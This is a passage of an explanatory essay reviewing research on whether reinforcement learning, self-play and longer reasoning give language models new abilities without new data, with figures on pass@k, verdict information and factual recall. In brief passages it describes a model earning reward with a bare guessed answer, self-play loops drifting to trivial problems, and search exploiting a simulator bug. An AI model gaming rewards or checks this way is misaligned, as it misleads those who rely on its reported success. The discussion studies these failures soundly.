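With such a limit, training on easy problems could put harder ones within reach. Suppose a hard problem needs two ideas, and the model has an independent 1% chance of thinking of each. It solves the problem once in 10,000 attempts on average, so pass@256 is only about 2.5%. Training on easier problems that need one idea each might raise both chances to 50%. The model would then solve the hard problem in 25% of attempts, and almost certainly at least once in 256, although nobody had supplied either idea. Values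 spread backwards from the end of a board game in much the same way. The main dispute is whether language models become able to solve new problems like this.

### How little a verdict carries

A verdict of right or wrong carries at most one bit of information, and it carries that much only if the model succeeds half the time. In general the amount is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

which is 0.47 bits at a success rate of 10% and 0.08 bits at 1%. At 1%, the model needs 100 attempts on average to get one success, and all 100 verdicts together carry about 8 bits. A solution written by a teacher can carry far more. If a student model needs half a bit to predict each token, a solution of 1,000 tokens carries 500 bits.

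These limits also apply to whole training runs. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model, on about 7,500 mathematics problems. The model attempted each problem eight times in each of 20 passes and received roughly 1.1 million verdicts. At one bit each, the verdicts would total about 140 kilobytes. They carried much less information than that, because by the end the model solved about 64% of the problems at least seven times out of eight. A verdict carries 0.54 bits when the model succeeds seven times out of eight, and almost none when it succeeds eight times out of eight.

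The model could not learn many new facts from so little information, but the information could still greatly change how the model uses what it knows. Similarly, in Achille and Soatto's result, a few bits can greatly speed up a solver.

The formula also suggests that problems of medium difficulty should help most, and *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found this in experiments with two small Qwen models. Training on medium problems alone helped more than training on easy or hard ones alone. Training on easy and medium problems together beat training on the full set, so adding the hard problems made the results worse.

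### Rules and answer keys

The source of a verdict matters as much as its size. In the number puzzle Countdown, a player combines given numbers to reach a target, and a verifier only has to do the arithmetic. Such verdicts, like those of the proof checker Lean, follow from the rules, so a model that trains on them receives no empirical information, just as AlphaZero received none.

The 7,500 problems came with an answer key written by people, which gives the model the results of someone else's work. The model could in principle have worked out the answers itself, since they follow from the questions, so Dietterich would say that the key adds nothing to the model's closure. If each answer takes ten bits to record, the whole key takes about 9 kilobytes. By the data processing inequality, even a million verdicts can't give the model more information than that about the key. People also chose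 the problems, and their choices give the model some information about what mathematicians find worth asking.

Another weakness of an answer key is that it usually checks only the final answer. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* describes a geometry problem for which the model wrote just the number 40, with no reasoning. The answer was correct, so training rewarded the guess. A proof checker would have rejected it, because it checks every step. When the researchers trained separate models on one hard problem each, some improved and others ended up worse than the base model. Such guesses may make up a large share of the rare successes on hard problems, which would explain the harm.

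Guessing also inflates pass@k. If a problem's answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, a model that guesses at random has a 23% chance of being right at least once in 256 attempts.

### Base models catch up

The dispute began in 2025, when Yang Yue and colleagues compared trained models with their base models over many attempts at each problem (large k). Trained models were more often right on the first attempt, but their advantage disappeared as the number of attempts grew, and base models sometimes solved more problems. The conclusion, as summarised in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026), is that training mostly shifts probability between solutions the base model could already write. A 2025 result from Karan and Du supports this view. According to *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (Bangera and Gupta, 2026),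 they roughly matched a trained model's performance without any training, by resampling a base model's answers and favouring those to which the model assigned high probability.

Other researchers replied that the training had been too short or the measure too crude. *ProRL* reported that longer, carefully controlled training lets models solve problems they could not solve before. Another group counted an attempt as a success only if both its reasoning and its answer were correct, and found that training did improve reasoning. This measure reduces the effect of lucky guesses, but it requires someone or something to judge the reasoning.

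### Problems gained and lost

Chen and colleagues found both gains and losses in the same model. They gave the base model 256 attempts at each of 976 problems from three benchmarks not used in training. It solved 711 problems at least once and failed the other 265 every time. After two passes through the training set, the model solved 70 of those 265. After all 20 passes, it solved only 38 of them and no longer solved 152 of the 711.

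Some of these changes are due to chance. A model that rarely solves a problem may solve it once in one set of 256 attempts and never in another. An unchanged model would gain and lose problems about equally often, so losing 152 and gaining 38 is good evidence that coverage shrank overall.

The evidence for new abilities is weaker. Of the 70 problems counted as early gains, 43 were solved only once. Chen and colleagues calculate that if a problem's success rate hasn't changed and the two tests together produce five successes, all five will fall in the later test about 3% of the time. Only 3 of the 70 gained problems had five or more successes, while the base model had solved 32 of the 152 lost problems at least five times.

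Chen and colleagues explain the losses with the formula for pass@k. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its estimated success rate is 1/8, and pass@256 is so close to 100% that further training on the problem can't raise it. Training can still make the model's most likely solutions more likely and its rarer ones less likely. The argument slightly overstates how little pass@256 can improve, because the true success rate may be well below 1/8. A problem with a true rate of 1% will show at least one success in about 8% of groups of eight attempts, and its pass@256 still has room to grow. When Chen and colleagues allow for this uncertainty, about 97% of the remaining benefit lies in problems with no success in eight attempts.

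They therefore tried giving most of the weight to problems the model rarely or never solved and skipping those it solved at least half the time.

| Benchmark | Base model, pass@256 | Ordinary training | Training weighted towards unsolved problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 96.2% | 92.0% | 96.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 78.5% | 68.7% | 78.5% |
| MinervaMath | 80.9% | 72.4% | 81.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 53.3% | 50.0% | 63.3% |

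The weighted training also raised pass@1 on OlympiadBench from 28.5% to 37.1%, so the model became more reliable without losing coverage. There is little sign that coverage increased, except on AIME 2025, where the ten-point gain is only three of 30 problems in a single run.

If all eight attempts fail, the model learns nothing under GRPO. But the method that Chen and colleagues used gives every failed attempt a negative reward, which makes the model less likely to repeat those attempts. It may then find a different approach, even though it has never been trained on a correct one.

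Zhou found a much smaller loss. Three training runs of a similar model, Qwen2.5-7B, raised pass@1 on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems, from 10.2% to 25.1% on average. Pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 68.3%, about as much as runs typically differ from each other. On MATH-500, an easier test, pass@256 rose by one point. Zhou argues that the losses are mainly on problems the base model rarely solved, but the supporting tables are hard to reconcile, since they list 654 lost problems of this kind and only 201 lost problems overall.

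Zhou's remedy is nearly the opposite of Chen and colleagues'. It applies GRPO only to problems that the base model solved at least once in eight attempts, and keeps the trained model close to the base model on the rest. Pass@256 rose to 73.0% and pass@1 to 29.0%. If training on unsolved problems prevents the loss in one study and excluding them from GRPO prevents it in the other, neither result can establish which problems cause it. Both remedies may work partly because they limit how often training reinforces the solutions the model already produces most.

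Stopping training early helped in both studies. Chen and colleagues' model gained only 0.4 points in pass@1 on two benchmarks between the fifth and twentieth training passes, and lost 4.6 points in pass@256. In a single run by Zhou, stopping after 300 of 1,000 steps gave the same pass@1 as full training and a pass@256 of 70.2%, just above the base model's.

### The opening moves of a number puzzle

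Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, used the number puzzle Countdown to find out what a model loses. They chose it because a program can list every solution. To make 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9, for example, a player can use 4 × 7 − 9 + 5 or 4 × 9 − 5 − 7. They trained Qwen2.5-3B and gave it 320 attempts at each of 150 new puzzles.

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 | Share of all solutions found |
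|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 0.1% | 22.8% | 9.7% |
| 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
| 150 | 32.3% | 45.7% | 15.2% |
| 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% | 11.1% |

Coverage, the number of puzzles the model could solve within 256 attempts, first grew and then shrank during training, so whether training seems to add capability depends on when researchers stop. Even after 275 steps, coverage was higher than the base model's. Part of that gain probably came from learning the required format, which fewer than 3% of the base model's answers followed. Format can't explain the later decline, though, because the model had mastered it by step 50.

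Zhou and Li then sorted the solutions by their opening, meaning the first number and the first operation. A model may miss a solution because it never tries the opening or because it can't finish the calculation. To separate these causes, they wrote the opening for the model and let it continue. After full training, the model produced solutions with a particular opening 1.8% of the time by itself and 21.2% of the time when the opening was supplied. The model from step 50 produced them only 11.3% of the time when the opening was supplied.

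In this experiment, reinforcement learning therefore nearly doubled the model's ability to finish solutions but made it less likely to start many of them. Zhou and Li recovered some of the variety without further training by blending the later layers of the final network with those from step 50. This increased the share of solutions found by 37% and did not lower pass@1.

A user who needs one correct answer may not care about the missing solutions. But those solutions matter if the model will guide another round of search, because each round can improve only on what the model still generates.

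### Training with some help from a teacher

Cai and colleagues report much larger gains. They trained five open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters in three rounds, each with the same steps:

1. The model makes 256 attempts at every training problem, which shows how hard each one is for that model.
2. A teacher writes detailed solutions to 20 problems. The model can solve ten of these only after many attempts and the other ten not at all.
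3. The model trains on the teacher's solutions.
4. Ordinary reinforcement learning follows, on a range of problems chosen to suit the model's level.

Pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points across the models and three benchmarks, whereas reinforcement learning without these steps lowered it by 0.5. The base models failed to solve 538 problems in 256 attempts, counting a problem once for each model that failed it. The trained models solved 226 of these but left 350 unsolved in total, so they must have failed on 38 that the base models had solved.

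This is good evidence that the whole procedure increases coverage, but weaker evidence that reinforcement learning does, because the teacher's solutions are outside information. Each solution can carry hundreds of times as many bits as a verdict. Even twenty solutions a round may be enough to show a model a useful approach that it then applies to thousands of problems.

The starting scores also look too low. Cai and colleagues report a pass@1 of 20.3% for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, while Molfetta and colleagues measured 84.4% with its reasoning mode off and 94.4% with it on. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the two groups report 9.2% and 46.4%. The test conditions seem to have lowered the starting scores, perhaps because of a length limit or a required format. Some of the 226 "new" problems may therefore have been solvable from the start.

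### A small model that lost nothing

Bangera and Gupta followed a smaller model, OLMo-2-1B, through 13 stages of training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Between the first and last stages, pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3% and pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. They conclude that the rise in pass@256 proves "the knowledge was already there".

That doesn't follow, because an unchanged set of solutions would leave pass@256 unchanged, so if more problems became solvable, the result is slight evidence of new ability. The increase is also tiny, about three of the 128 problems Bangera and Gupta tested. Their earliest stage comes 200 steps into training, so the figures can't show what the model could do before reinforcement learning. In Zhou and Li's experiment, coverage on Countdown had already peaked and declined by that point.

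Their other experiment supports the conclusion better. They inserted arithmetic mistakes into the model's solutions and trained simple predictors to detect them from the model's internal numbers. The predictors worked about equally well at every stage of training, so training doesn't seem to have changed how the model represents these mistakes. A similar predictor could easily tell early stages from late ones at the final answer, but barely could in the steps before it. This suggests that training changed how the model gives its answer more than how it does the arithmetic, at least in a model this small on problems it could already mostly solve.

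### Why checking can help when it adds no information

If verdicts carry so little information, it isn't obvious why reinforcement learning works better than training directly on the same information. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) studied this question in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, using human judgements about which of two summaries of an online post is better. These judgements are empirical information, because nobody can derive people's tastes from rules.

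One way to use the judgements is to train the language model on them directly, so that it makes the preferred summaries more likely. The other is to first train a second network, the *reward model*, to predict the judgements. The language model then writes 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranks them, and the language model trains on the best and worst. By the data processing inequality, the reward model can't contain more information about people's tastes than the judgements did, and new summaries from the language model add none. Swamy and colleagues prove that the two methods give the same result under ideal conditions, one of which is that the reward model and the language model can express the same preferences.

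In practice, the two-stage method's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher when GPT-4o compared the summaries, although both methods used the same starting model, judgements and training procedure. Swamy and colleagues argue that this is because judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A network can learn a simple judge from fewer examples, and the second stage then has to search only among language models that some simple judge would score highly, while direct training has to search among all possible language models. With unlimited judgements, the advantage should disappear.

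They tested this by making judging and writing about equally hard. When the summaries had only two words, the advantage shrank to about one point. It vanished when they scored summaries by how many words each shared, in order, with a particular human-written reference summary. A judge then needs to know the reference, and anyone who knows it can copy it.

Both results fit the explanation, but neither rules out other causes. In one experiment, the two-word summaries left less room for any method to improve, and GPT-4o supplied the judgements instead of people. In the other, the reward model may have failed to learn a score that depends on a text it wasn't given, and no method can gain much from an inaccurate reward model.

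Swamy and colleagues also considered whether new summaries might help by saving computation, as filling in more squares makes a Sudoku easier even if the original squares already determine the solution. Performance hardly improved when they nearly tripled the number of posts, which they took as evidence against this explanation. But the result shows only that the additional summaries didn't help. The first batch could still have helped by saving computation, and in most of the examples from games and cellular automata, computation did make information easier to use.

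The gap between checking an answer and producing one is especially large when the verifier is computed from rules, because the model doesn't have to learn to judge answers. In Countdown, for example, checking the arithmetic in a proposed solution is trivial, but finding a solution takes a search. But a large gap isn't enough for the model to learn. A combination lock with a trillion settings is easy to check, yet a model learns almost nothing from trying settings at random, because every verdict is "wrong" and no wrong setting is closer to the right one than another. The model must sometimes succeed, and its successes must have something in common with other problems. Networks failed on rule 30 for a similar reason, although a few lines of code are enough to check a prediction.

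### From board games to mathematics

If training brings out general habits of reasoning, the verified problems may not need to be about the subject the model is meant to improve at. Molfetta and colleagues trained language models on records of searches in four board games, including Connect Four and a simplified Othello. A program trained by self-play ran 50 simulations for each move, and the researchers turned the results into text that compared the best move with an alternative and described what would happen next. They also included simple questions about the board. Their most successful training method had a teacher correct the model's own answers.

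Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 24.1% to 36.6%, and its win rate in board games it had not trained on rose from 15% to 45%. The training records contain no mathematics lessons, so the model can't have learned algebra from them. A control experiment replaced the search program with a bot that follows a few fixed rules and doesn't search.

| Model | Before training | Trained on the rule bot | Trained on search records |
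|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 24.1% | 33.9% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning mode off | 48.3% | 51.0% | 51.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning mode on | 74.9% | 74.9% | 75.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.5% | 19.3% | 19.2% |

For the smallest Qwen model, the rule bot produced 9.8 points of the 12.5-point gain, so most of the gain didn't depend on search. This model is the only base model in the table, and the others had already learned to follow instructions. It probably learned to work through a problem and put its answer in the required form, which people had already taught the other models. The remaining 2.7 points may come from the comparisons in the search records, but search gave the other three models at most 0.4 points more than the rule bot did.

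Transfer to new games is a little more convincing. With reasoning mode on, Qwen3-8B's win rate rose from 53.7% to 62.7% after training on search records and to 55.8% after training on the rule bot. Its math performance barely changed, so what it learned from the searches seems to be more about games than about general reasoning.

Varying the rules of the games also helped. When Molfetta and colleagues trained the smallest Qwen model on many slightly different versions of five base games, its average mathematics score reached 39.2% with the same number of training steps. A model that sees the same position under different rules can't rely on remembering good moves.

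### Self-play without a board

In chess, self-play provides suitable opponents, and the rules decide who won. Some researchers have tried to get the same effect with language models by having one model both invent problems and solve them. For coding problems, a computer can check the answers by running the programs, so this training needs no human data once the base model has been trained.

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) report in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* that self-play loops often improve quickly and then stall or get worse. In one earlier system, the model drifted towards trivial problems, such as programs that return their input. A lazy chess player loses, but a model that invents easy problems may not be penalized unless its reward accounts for difficulty.

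Liu and colleagues used epiplexity to measure how much structure a particular model can find in the invented problems. They tried three kinds of coding problem: predicting a program's output, finding an input that gives a certain output, and writing a program from examples of both. Writing programs had by far the highest epiplexity. More capable models invented problems with more structure. But as the model solving the problems grew, epiplexity rose and then fell, perhaps because the largest models could memorise the examples instead of learning patterns.

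When Liu and colleagues repeated the loop several times, epiplexity fluctuated dramatically instead of growing steadily. This fits the stalls, although the experiments were small and they acknowledge that the measure isn't yet widely validated. A fall in epiplexity is also ambiguous, because the problems may have become so easy that the solver has nothing left to learn, or so hard that they look like noise to it. Measuring time-bounded entropy as well would distinguish the two cases.

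Liu and colleagues propose giving the model more parameters and more time as the problems get harder, and updating the problem-setter whenever the solver improves. They also want the model to find documents about whatever it keeps getting wrong and use them to write new problems. That would make the loop less like AlphaZero, because the documents can contain facts that no amount of self-play would produce.

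## What can only new data supply?

Self-play can't supply the facts in a document. But text also has patterns, such as repetition and nesting, that appear in many unrelated kinds of data, and a network might learn those by computation alone. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) tested this by training networks entirely on the outputs of programs that another network had written, then measuring how well the trained networks predicted text, images and sound.

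### Predicting text without having read any

Two transformers start with random weights. The *generator* writes short programs and the *learner* predicts their outputs. The programming language has eight basic instructions and ten shortcuts, which could express any computation if time and memory were unlimited. Each round has four steps:

1. The generator writes a batch of programs.
2. A computer runs them, and each produces a sequence of bytes (numbers from 0 to 255).
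3. The learner trains to predict each byte from the bytes before it.
4. The generator trains to write more programs like the ones that earned a high reward.

Cowsik and colleagues compare how the learner's weights would change if it trained on a program's output with how they have changed over the latter half of training so far. The program's reward is high when the two changes lie along the same line. Output that the learner has already mastered earns little because it would barely change the weights. Noise also earns little because it would change them in unrelated directions, whereas if the reward were for output that the learner finds hard to predict, a program could earn it by printing random bytes.

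As computation C increased, the loss on natural data fell along a power law:

L(C) = E + A · C^(−α)

Here L is the number of bits needed to record each byte, and E is the lower limit that L approaches. For web text α was 0.123, so ten times the computation removes about a quarter of the gap between L and E. Published exponents for networks trained directly on text range from 0.048 to 0.099.

Performance can differ even when the exponents are similar, because the loss floors differ. The table gives losses in bits per byte for learners with 1 million parameters. The learners in the middle column trained on programs drawn at random from the same language.

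| Test data | Random programs | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 7.75 | 5.34 |
| Melodies | 7.09 | 2.20 |
| Audio | 3.93 | 2.27 |
| DNA | 3.02 | 2.29 |
| Random bytes | 8.02 | 8.02 |

Self-play lowered the loss on every kind of data except random bytes, which have no structure to learn. But 5.34 bits is a poor result for text. A predictor that knew only how often each character occurs in English would score below 5, and language models trained on text need about 1 bit or less. The DNA file records the four bases in runs of capital and lowercase letters. A predictor that always got the case right but knew nothing about the bases would need 2 bits, so the learner may have learned little about DNA itself.

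Larger networks trained on random programs also improved much more slowly as computation increased. None of 164 million random programs printed a Fibonacci-like, geometric, quadratic or cubic sequence. The generator found all four within 512 rounds, or about half a million new programs. A third method, training on sentences from randomly chosen grammars, did better than self-play on text and code but worse on images, music and speech.

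### Universal structure and contingent information

Cowsik and colleagues explain these results by splitting what a network learns from data into two parts. *Universal structure* is the patterns that many sources of data share. *Contingent information* is whatever is specific to one source, such as its facts and symbols, and corresponds to empirical information. Their formula for the loss is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D_c^β + C/D_u^γ

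where N is the number of parameters, D_c is the effective amount of contingent information, D_u is the effective amount of universal structure, and C is now a constant. Self-play increases only D_u, so the contingent term stays fixed and raises the floor.

For example, suppose the floor E is 0.6 bits, the contingent term is 2 bits, the universal term is 3 bits, and the term for network size is negligible. If the universal term shrinks by a quarter for every tenfold increase in self-play, a thousandfold increase lowers the loss from 5.6 bits to about 3.9, but no amount of self-play can lower it below 2.6, the sum of the floor and the contingent term.

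The formula fits the curves, but the experiments don't measure D_c or D_u separately. Taken literally, the formula gives an infinite loss when D_c is zero, so the learner must get some contingent information. One source is the *context*, the earlier part of the sequence it is predicting, so a system trained without data can still learn from data when someone uses it. When the learner saw examples of two numbers and their sum, it began to add correctly after about four examples and had largely worked out the rule by eight, with no change to its weights. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) describes another model that never trains on real text and infers whatever it knows of a language from its context.

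The networks all had fewer than 25 million parameters, so nobody knows whether the curves continue at the size of commercial models. Cowsik and colleagues also used the loss on web text and DNA to choose training settings, and picked their reward after trying several at small scale.

### Can structure replace text?

*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) proposes that text is useful for early training mainly because of its structure, not its meaning. If so, a developer could generate data with that structure and use a small amount of text to teach the meaning.

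Cowsik and colleagues started ordinary training from a network already trained by self-play. On audio, it converged after 320 million tokens, compared with 496 million from random weights. On images, it took 421 million instead of 588 million. The final losses differed much less. The token counts exclude the self-play, which was allotted 34 billion tokens. Each run saved about 170 million tokens, so a developer would have to reuse the network about 200 times to offset the self-play.

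Synthetic data does worse than text when the two share a fixed computation budget. In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) used up to a tenth of the computation to train models on synthetic data or code before training them on text. These models never predicted new text better than models trained only on text. Even when only 100 million tokens of text were available, repeating them worked better than using any of the synthetic data.

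A replication of a 5.4% improvement from cellular automata found that the gain depended on the network's starting weights. Better starting weights helped the ordinary method more and closed the gap. *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning* (2026) similarly found that even training on random numbers gave slightly better results than no preparation, so part of the benefit may come from putting the weights in a convenient range.

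Stern and colleagues found gains when they added synthetic training and text was scarce, at 50 and 100 million tokens, but the gains had disappeared by 1 billion. They didn't test self-play. Cowsik and colleagues also added computation to small datasets, of 146 to 255 million tokens, so their savings might disappear with more data too.

### Facts a model holds and facts it never saw

A language model that reasons for longer also does extra computation without new data. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, apply the data processing inequality to this case: reasoning can't give an answer more information about a fact than the model already held. If the correct answer is equally likely to be any of m possibilities, and the model holds I bits of information about it, the chance of a wrong answer is at least

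1 − (I + 1) / log₂ m

Suppose a model has to give someone's birthday, which could be any of 365 days. If it has 2 bits of information about the date, it can be right at most 35% of the time, however long it reasons. If it has none, it can only guess, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right. The bound doesn't apply to facts that a model can work out from other facts, such as the solution to a chess position.

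Zhao and colleagues tested 14 models on factual questions without letting them look anything up. Longer reasoning rarely gave a consistent improvement, and it often made models attempt questions they would otherwise have declined. For gpt-oss-20b, 95% of the new wrong answers on one test came from such questions. With a search tool, more reasoning raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% on a different test. Without the tool, nearly twenty times as much reasoning left its accuracy unchanged and raised its rate of wrong answers by more than ten percentage points.

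But a model may fail to recall a fact it has stored. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, distinguished these failures from missing facts using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They gave each model the passage leading up to a fact and counted the fact as stored if the model could usually supply it without reasoning. They then asked about the fact without the passage, in both directions. For example, they asked where Oasis played their first show, and which band played its first show at the Boardwalk club.

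GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored at least 95% of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall a quarter to a third of them. Across models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that were stored but not directly recalled, and at most 20% of those that weren't stored. Some of that 20% may be good guesses, or stored facts the test missed.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found two reasons why reasoning helps with recall. One is the extra computation. When they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy on one set of questions was 26.2%, compared with 20.6% for no reasoning. The other is that related facts make the answer easier to find, as when the model listed the first nine kings of Nepal before naming the tenth. But false facts can mislead the model. Answers were right 41.4%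 of the time when every fact in the reasoning was true, and 26.4% when at least one was false. Harder questions explain part of that difference, but the effect remained among attempts at the same question.

*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can also improve recall. The model gets better at retrieving knowledge it already has, much as AlphaZero gets better at finding what follows from the rules.

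Models hold fewer obscure facts, so reasoning can recover less. Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, tested five open models on 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia and counted a fact as known if at least three quarters of a model's answers were right. Reasoning raised the share of facts that Gemma-4-12B knew from 6.5% to 9.0% in Arabic and from 10.0% to 11.7% in English.

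They conclude that the unknown facts are missing from the models, since 91–98% of them never came up in eight attempts. This is probably true of many, but unlike Calderon and colleagues, they didn't give the models the original passages, so some facts may be stored but hard to reach. They also found that at least 98.8% of the reasoning on unknown facts led to wrong answers, which is less surprising given that they had defined a fact as unknown if fewer than a quarter of the answers were right.

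### What hidden cards are worth

A card player may know every rule and still lack an important fact. Kelidari, Haghi and Salmani (2026), in *A Gold-Standard Study of What Makes a Lightweight Game-Playing Agent Strong*, measured this in Gin Rummy, where two players each hold ten hidden cards and try to arrange them in groups. Their benchmark was an expert program that follows fixed rules and uses only its own hand and the top discard.

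One search used only the information a player is allowed to see, dealing the unseen cards at random before each simulated game, or *rollout*. It beat the expert in 10% of games with 10 rollouts per move and in 26% with 120. Another search used the true deal, including the opponent's hand, and won 41% of games with 10 rollouts per move and 85% with 120.

The 59-point gap at 120 rollouts is larger than the value of the hidden cards, because searching over random deals also causes an error called *strategy fusion*. Suppose Bob can take a safe option that wins 60% of the time, or continue and then guess whether Alice's hidden card is red or black. Each simulated deal specifies the card, so the search always selects the correct guess and continuing seems to win every time. If Bob follows the search and continues in the real game, he can't see the card and wins only half the time. The best legal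 play wins 60%, and a player who sees the card wins 100%. Of the 50-point gap between following the search and seeing the card, 10 points come from strategy fusion and 40 from the missing information.

In Gin Rummy, the expert wins about half its games against a copy of itself, so a player can match that rate against it without seeing the hidden cards. At least 24 of the 59 points therefore come from the weakness of the legal search, and at most 35 depend on seeing the hidden cards.

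Having the information isn't enough either. When Kelidari and colleagues gave a learning network the opponent's hand as an extra input, the network won 24.7% of games against the expert, compared with 25.5% without the hand. They used only four training runs and didn't check whether the network used the cards. Still, the network showed nothing like the improvement that the search gained from the same information.

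### When the rules themselves have to be learned

A system that doesn't know the rules has to learn them from observation. MuZero, which Julian Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2020, does this for board games and Atari video games. It trains a network to predict the reward, the value and a good policy after each action, then searches through those predictions instead of real positions. It matched AlphaZero at chess although its search had no built-in rules. It learned the rules from the legal moves and results of the games it played, so its training supplied facts that AlphaZero's designers had written in.

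Learned rules can be wrong, which limits what search can add. In Go, MuZero kept getting stronger as it searched for longer. In Atari games, the gains were smaller and levelled off at around 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggested that the learned model was less accurate there.

With an inaccurate simulator, searching longer can even lead to a worse plan. Suppose a robot's simulator scores most plans correctly, with values spread evenly from 0 to 1. One plan in a thousand triggers a bug that lets the robot's foot pass through the floor. The simulator scores such a plan 2, but the real robot falls, which is worth −1. The robot tries some random plans in the simulator and carries out the one with the highest score.

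| Plans tried | Average score in the simulator | Average value in reality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 1.09 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 1.63 | −0.26 |

The simulated score keeps rising even after the search has gone too far, so nothing in the simulator reveals the problem, but a single fall in the real world would.

Language models may have a similar problem when they predict what will happen in a described situation. In *HalluWorld* (2026), longer reasoning reduced Claude Sonnet 4.6's error rate from 2.8% to 1.1% on questions it could answer by reading the description carefully. On questions about what would happen next, its error rate rose from 19.7% to 24.0%, and Claude Opus 4.6 showed the same pattern. This may be because a longer simulation gives a model more chances to invent a false intermediate state, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

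### How to audit a claim of learning without data

Outside facts can enter a system in ways that are easy to overlook. An audit can follow these steps:

1. State what the system learned and which information it was supposed to do without.
2. List every way in which outside facts could enter: the rules, starting positions, labels or answer keys, opponents, the network's design, tuning, the choice of the final version, and help during the test.
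3. For each one, ask whether its content follows from the rules. If it does, it saved the system computation. If it doesn't, it supplied empirical information.
4. Estimate how much information it could carry.
5. Remove or replace it, train again and measure the difference.

Step 4 often gives a simple limit, because choosing the best of n versions passes on at most log₂ n bits. Cowsik and colleagues tuned four main settings for each size of network. If each setting had ten possible values, the choice could carry about 13 bits, far too few to hold an English vocabulary. But a few well-chosen bits can greatly speed up learning, so step 5 is still necessary.

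Kelidari and colleagues never trained on the expert, but they used it to decide which saved version of each network to keep. This small channel had a measurable effect. In nine runs, the best version beat the last by 2.5 percentage points on average, though part of that is luck, since the highest of several noisy measurements is usually too high. *PRECOCIAL* (2026) relies on this channel much more heavily, because it searches for programs that generate training data and keeps those that lead to good results on the final task.

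ChessBench and AlphaZero differ at almost every point on the list.

| Channel | ChessBench transformer | AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | In Stockfish and the list of legal moves | Given to the search |
| Positions | 10 million games between people | 44 million games against itself |
| Labels | Stockfish's assessments | Its own searches and game results |
| Human chess knowledge | Indirectly, through Stockfish | None in the evaluation |
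| Network design | General-purpose transformer | Layout that matches the board |
| Tuning | Tests on smaller chess networks | Mostly settings carried over from Go |
| Help during play | Stockfish in some won positions | None |

The games in ChessBench are empirical information, because the rules of chess don't determine which openings people like or which mistakes they make. These human games probably matter, since chess networks play worse in unfamiliar positions. Training a second network on positions from computer games would show how much they matter.

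The labels are harder to classify because they are partly consequences of the rules of chess and partly human estimates of those consequences. Stockfish computed them by search, but Ruoss and colleagues point out that the network it uses to evaluate positions learned from an earlier version of Stockfish that contained human rules of thumb. Stockfish's help in won positions is the easiest source of information to test, by switching that help off and replaying the tournament.

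So ChessBench isn't an example of learning without outside data, and Ruoss and colleagues don't present it as one.

AlphaZero comes much closer. It learned chess without human games, since its positions and labels all came from the rules and its own play. Outside information still entered through its learning method, which people chose using years of research on games, including matches against people, that showed which networks and searches work well. If researchers had compared a million designs, their choice would carry only about 20 bits, but without those bits AlphaZero might have learned far more slowly.

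### Ceilings, costs and changes in the rules

Computation from known rules has a fixed limit. In a board game, that limit is perfect play, which Jones's networks reached in Hex. Observation has a different limit. Alice can learn how often a poker opponent bluffs, but even if she knows the exact rate, she can't be sure whether the opponent will bluff on the next hand.

If the opponent bluffs about half the time, Alice needs to see around 100 relevant hands to know the rate to within 10 percentage points, and around 10,000 to know it to within 1. More processors can speed up self-play, because many games can run at the same time, but they won't make the opponent play faster. Anyone who repeats the self-play calculation will also get the same answer without meeting the opponent.

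If the rules change and someone announces the new ones, computation is enough to adapt. In the version of Nim that Paul More described to Bouton, whoever takes the last object loses. For piles of up to 3, 4 and 5, this rule reverses only 8 of the 120 verdicts, those for positions where no pile has more than one object. Bob can find them by filling in the table again. A search can use the new rule on its next move, but a trained network will keep making the old choices until someone retrains it.

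If nobody announces the change, more computation only makes the old answer more precise. An opponent can stop bluffing without breaking any rule of poker, and Alice's 10,000 old hands will then mislead her. She can discover the change only by watching new hands, and the more weight she gives to the old ones, the longer it will take.
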